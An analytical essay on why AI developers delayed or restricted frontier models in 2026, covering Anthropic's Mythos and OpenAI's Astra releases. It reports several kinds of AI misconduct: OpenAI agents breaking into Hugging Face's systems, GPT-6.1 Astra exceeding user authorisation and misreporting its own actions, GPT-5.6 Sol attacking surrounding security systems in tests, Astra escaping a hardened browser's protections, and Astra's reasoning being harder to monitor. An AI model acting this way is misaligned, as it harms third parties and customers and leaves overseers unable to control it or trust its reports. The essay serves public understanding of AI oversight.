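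Simon Willison, an independent software developer, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified in this case. He also checked Anthropic's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found the fix, dated 25 March, in code of about that age, so Anthropic had reported at least one flaw privately almost two weeks before the announcement. This rules out a bluff, but a company seeking publicity would also prefer a real discovery to an invented one.

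Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* sought outside opinions, partly because its author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, called Glasswing "really necessary" and expected freely downloadable models to find flaws just as well within about six months. Cisco's security chief agreed about the urgency, but Cisco was a Glasswing partner. None of the experts in the article thought the restriction unnecessary.

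The best evidence on the other side comes from two maintainers of widely used software, although neither was arguing against Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel and Daniel Stenberg of the data-transfer tool curl both said, in remarks Willison collected, that AI-written reports of security flaws had recently gone from worthless to good. They said this before the Glasswing announcement, so many of those reports probably came from models already on sale. Their experience supports Anthropic's claim that the danger was real, but it also suggests that withholding one model would contain only part of that danger.

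Four business reasons could have kept the model off the market too. They predict different prices, partners and release dates.

| Explanation | Price | Partners | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of hacking | Cheap or free for defenders | Owners of software that many people depend on, including those who can't pay | When safeguards pass their tests, or defenders have fixed the flaws |
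| Shortage of computing | High, to limit demand | Customers who pay most for each hour of computing | When new chips arrive or the model becomes cheaper to run |
| High running cost | High enough to cover the cost | Anyone willing to pay | As soon as Anthropic has set a price |
| Publicity | Makes little difference | Famous names | While people are still talking about the model |
| Share offering | High, to show investors revenue | Large customers who might sign long contracts | Early enough for sales to appear in the accounts |

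Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the partners, but their inclusion fits every row of the table, since they are rich, famous and responsible for software that billions of people use. The Linux Foundation's inclusion is more informative, because a nonprofit that supports free software can't outbid a bank for access. Anthropic also gave the partners $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. A company that delayed a release because the model was too expensive to run would be unlikely to give away so much usage.

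A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out as a motive. A general release would have attracted many businesses that use models heavily, so limiting access to a few dozen organisations would have saved Anthropic a great deal of capacity, even with $100 million in free credits. By comparison, Platformer calculated that the tokens Meta's staff had used in one recent month would have cost $900 million at the price of Opus 4.6.

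But a shortage doesn't by itself give a company a reason to withhold its best model, because the company will want to use its chips where they earn most. Suppose, with invented figures, that Mythos Preview needed three times as much computing per token as Opus and could sell for twice the price. An hour of chip time would then earn a third less on Mythos than on Opus, and Anthropic should have held Mythos back. If Mythos needed only one and a half times as much computing, the same hour would earn a third more on Mythos, and Anthropic should have released it and rationed Opus. The explanation therefore depends on how much more computing Mythos needs than Opus, which only Anthropic knows.

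The June release provides better evidence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so a request to either uses about the same amount of computing. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners, and the difference between them is which subjects they will handle. Neither a shortage of computing nor a high running cost can explain why Anthropic kept only Mythos 5 from the general public.

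In April, however, Anthropic had withheld the model for every purpose, including ordinary programming and office work. A shortage would explain this. The danger of hacking would explain it only if Anthropic had no filter good enough to separate the dangerous uses from the rest, which is what the company said. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on an Opus model. If the next Opus models came without them, an analyst would have reason to doubt the safety explanation.

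The share offering explains the release better than it explains the restriction, because investors like revenue and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails. She said it had wanted to open the model safely "as soon as we could", and that it might block some harmless requests at first. The coming share sale could explain why Anthropic released the model with a broad biology filter instead of waiting for a more precise one, but so could ordinary competition.

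Publicity may have affected the date of the April announcement, since Anthropic had little reason to keep quiet once its draft blog post had leaked. Anthropic had already warned in the draft that such models would outpace defenders, so the concern predated the leak, but it wrote the draft for the same public as the announcement.

The danger of hacking is a strong explanation for who got access and a moderate one for why Anthropic held the model back. The company's safety framework is a poor explanation, since its thresholds don't cover cyberattacks by users. If concern for safety was the cause, the people in charge acted on their own judgement rather than on a published rule.

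### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Astra models had a more eventful year.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Members of Congress introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after OpenAI's models break into the systems of Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra has "Critical" hacking ability, and pauses some internal work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
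| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI judges that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |
| Late September | News reports say OpenAI has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

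The evidence on the August slowdown is what we would expect if a safety framework had caused it. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before it tested Astra. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded the night before the announcement that Astra might be at that level.

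Later tests supported the alarm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an attack in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test on 20 recent flaws in a browser component, Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. The framework calls for safeguards during development at this level of capability, so OpenAI added isolated test environments, better protection for the model's weights and closer monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slower pace.

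These measures required substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored activity. On that estimate, a developer that monitored everything would need six data centres for work that would otherwise need five.

The main rival explanation is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself gives as a reason alongside the threshold. The two causes can be told apart because Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI dates the two-week training pause from the incident. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The break-in can explain that rule, but the threshold can't, because OpenAI had rated Sol only "High", which is below the threshold. The threshold does explain a further requirement,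 added from 7 August, to monitor every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing.

So the two causes produced different parts of the slowdown. The evidence for this is largely OpenAI's own account, and a company would rather say it had followed its policy than admit to an embarrassing accident. But OpenAI admitted to both causes and said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. A company trying to give the framework all the credit would have left out both the accident and the need to go beyond the framework.

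The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) lists several other pressures at the time: Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents, the White House was increasing its contacts with AI executives, and the European Union had just gained powers to inspect models and keep them off its market. Any of these could have made OpenAI more cautious, but none explains why it acted on 7 August or why its strictest rules applied to Astra and other work involving hacking. A test result explains both, although OpenAI controlled when it ran the tests.

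Commercial pressure mostly favoured a quick release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observes that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a company trying to regain the initiative. Slowing down therefore put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. The phased launch may have offset some of that disadvantage, because its resemblance to the Mythos launch suggested to customers that Astra was just as powerful. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of hacking risks. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos for the same reason in April, but OpenAI also slowed development.

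The length of the delay and the reason it ended are harder to establish. Only 27 days passed between the alarm and the first release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that meeting the company's safety standards had taken "some extra time", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. If OpenAI had always meant to launch in early September, customers waited hardly any longer than planned, and the delay mainly affected research.

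OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model behaved better than its predecessor in alignment tests, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI was relying on monitoring that reasoning as one of its safeguards against unauthorised actions. The company may have reasonably judged that better behaviour made up for the weakness. But its standards evidently allowed such trade-offs, and an outsider can't tell how much the wish to launch influenced the judgement.

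### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. The model was meant to do more complex work with less human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, explained the decision by saying the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

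September was a bad month to release a model with those faults. Amodei (2026) had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the delay as part of a wider push to hold back increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures caught up. OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so a second incident would have looked much worse than the first.

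These pressures alone don't explain the cancellation, because OpenAI released other models under the same pressures. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only a week earlier. Those models may have attracted less attention than a new Astra, but the failed tests are still the obvious reason OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 differently.

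The pressures may have mattered earlier, by raising the standard GPT-6.1 had to meet. On 18 August OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as one reason. If GPT-6.1 would have passed under the old standard, the cancellation would not have happened without the break-in, even though its immediate cause was a test result.

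Product quality is harder to rule out as a motive, because a developer who cared only about quality would run the same test, find the same failure and make the same decision. A programming agent that reports unfinished work as finished is a bad product. In comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker that cared only about sales would also hold that car back.

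The cancellation itself is therefore very weak evidence of the motive. Suppose a developer that cared only about safety would cancel such a model 80 per cent of the time, and one that cared only about quality would do so 70 per cent of the time. After the cancellation, an analyst who had thought the two motives equally likely would put the probability of safety at 53 per cent.

It helps to consider the two failures separately because they harm different people. False reports mainly harm the customer, who relies on work that the model hasn't done. A model that exceeds its authority can harm strangers, as Hugging Face found, and customers may even like it for a while because it gets more done. Product quality explains the decision well if the false reports were enough to stop the launch, but safety explains it better if OpenAI would have cancelled over the excess of authority alone, even if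 customers wanted the model. Jain mentioned both failures, and a public statement can't show which one led to the decision.

OpenAI's comparison of the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, fits ordinary quality control. Software companies routinely block a new version that does worse than the old one, whereas a capability threshold does not change from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra also set an unusually high standard. In OpenAI's tests at the start of the month, it never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 per cent of cases. OpenAI had just called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so it would have looked foolish releasing a worse one a few weeks later.

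On the other hand, OpenAI could have offered GPT-6.1 to a few willing companies with a warning. It had staged the launch of GPT-6 Astra that way, and a company interested only in sales would have been tempted to do it again. Withholding the model from everyone is mild evidence of concern for people other than customers. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had needed the money, but it had launched three new models that month.

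Jain's explanation does not mention a risk threshold, so OpenAI's safety committee may have used its power under the agreement with Delaware to halt releases. The committee's minutes would show whether it did. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that he welcomed the decision but that outsiders needed a way to find out how the company had reached it.

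How long the delay lasted depends on whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of GPT-6.1. Davis (2026) says in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* that OpenAI would keep the same base model for further research. If GPT-6.2 came from that base and passed the two tests, OpenAI repaired the fault and released the result about a month late, as we would expect from its stated reason. If GPT-6.2 scored no better than GPT-6.1, the more likely reason for the November release is competition from Anthropic, which launched Fable 5.2 that month.

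### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The announcement covered more than one delay, and some reports treated them as one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the six-week delay, which concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment.

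*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) explains the six-week delay by quoting a different passage, about misuse classifiers. But that passage describes a separate pause in the general release of new models, which lasts until Anthropic has improved its classifiers. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay will postpone a release only indirectly, since a model that starts training later will probably be ready later.

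Amodei says that no incident caused the six-week delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

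Much of this work would also make sense for a company that cared only about profit. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and a thief who sold them to a competitor would hurt shareholders at least as much as the public. Better alignment also makes a better product, as the GPT-6.1 case suggests. The reallocation of staff is therefore good evidence that Anthropic did the work, but much weaker evidence of its motives.

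Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, suggested that there might be no real pause. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training. If so, January was always the natural time to begin the next run. A computing shortage gives a similar prediction, because chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers. Amodei's statement that the run had been due in November contradicts Archimedes's explanation but not the shortage explanation. Another reader replied that such a public statement would be risky to fake, because an employee who knew better could expose it. That is a fair point, but it applies better to the date than to the motive, which few employees would know.

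The effect of the delay on dangerous progress may also be small. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which Amodei admits will recover some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most 7 per cent of six weeks, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The commercial cost may still be large, because customers buy finished models and a late one loses sales. But if the estimate is right, the pause is an inefficient choice for a developer whose main aim is to slow dangerous progress.

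Lifland considers a rule that received less attention more important. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. He estimates that keeping to this rule through a period of very rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The rule doesn't benefit customers or protect the company's property, so it is better evidence of concern for safety than the larger delay. Its weakness is that Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes.

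The announcement can't have been an attempt to raise the price of the shares Anthropic sold in its offering, because the company had already sold them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) gives 19 November as the date of the company's stock market debut, eleven days before the essay. The sale may still have made the delay easier to afford, and Anthropic no longer had to worry that the news would put off buyers in the offering.

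Politics is a more plausible influence on the date. Amodei proposed a federal law in the same essay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that power in Washington was about to shift. Democrats had won a majority in the House of Representatives and had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A company that asks Congress to slow everyone down is more persuasive if it has already slowed down a little itself. Amodei calls Anthropic's steps a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wants in law. Those steps probably came from both conviction and a wish to influence the rules.

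Anthropic also published research that day on breaking some forms of encryption, after reports the day before that it was coming. Gangwar mentions the coincidence. The news may have affected when Anthropic announced the delay, but the run had been due in November, so the company must have decided on the delay earlier. Its staff would have known about the research before the public did, and a model that can find weaknesses in encryption is a good reason to protect weights better. If the research did influence the decision, it would support the stated reason for the delay rather than be an alternative to it.

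How much Anthropic gave up by delaying depends partly on its competitors. Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If Anthropic expected to keep its place anyway, it gave up less than the length of the delay suggests.

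The pause in releases is even harder to judge. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't name the models or give dates, and says only that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The classifiers may have let too many dangerous requests through, or they may have blocked too many harmless ones, which caused Anthropic plenty of trouble in 2026. If Anthropic was trying to avoid another summer of complaints about biology questions, the pause was partly a commercial decision.

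### What January would have to show

Anthropic has said that it will postpone the training run again if its safety and security work is not far enough along by January. That makes the stated reason testable. Support for it would need four things:

- a written standard for security and alignment, dated before the run begins, that says what Anthropic was missing in November
- an assessment, preferably by the outside evaluators now working inside the company, that it has since met the standard
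- a start date that follows the assessment, and not a delivery of chips or a competitor's launch
- records of what the computers reserved for November did in the meantime.

An extension of the delay would be more informative than an on-time start. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the run starts on time if safety work is the real reason for the delay, and a 95 per cent chance if January was always the natural date. An on-time start would then modestly reduce the odds of the safety explanation, multiplying them by about 0.6. A late start would multiply them by 8, if the analyst could rule out ordinary causes such as late chip deliveries. A January start with Anthropic's own standard unmet would damage its account the most.

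The release pause needs a different check. If Anthropic launches a more capable model with classifiers that miss fewer attacks but still annoy customers, it probably paused because of the danger to the public. If the new classifiers mainly block fewer harmless questions, customer demand is the better explanation.

The table gives the best-supported explanation for each part of each delay, how strong the verdict is, and the evidence that would do most to change it.

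| Delay | Why it happened | Why it began then | What it covered | Why it ended | What would change the verdict most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Danger of hacking (moderate) | The March leak (weak) | Danger of hacking (strong) | Better safeguards and a wish to sell (moderate) | How much computing Mythos Preview needed per token, compared with Opus |
| Astra in August | The framework and the Hugging Face break-in (strong) | A test result (moderate) | The threshold for rules specific to Astra, the break-in for wider ones (strong) | Safeguards that met OpenAI's standard, with pressure from rivals (weak) | The launch date OpenAI had planned before 7 August |
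| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed tests (strong), whether for safety or for product quality (open) | Failed tests shortly before a planned launch (moderate) | Concern for people besides customers (weak) | Open | A record of which failed test settled the decision |
| Anthropic's pretraining run | Safety and security work (weak) | Open | Security and alignment work (weak) | Due to end in January at the earliest | The training schedule as it stood before the decision |
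| Anthropic's pause in releases | Classifiers below standard (moderate), whether too leaky or too strict (open) | Open | Open | Open | Test results showing which kind of error the classifiers made |
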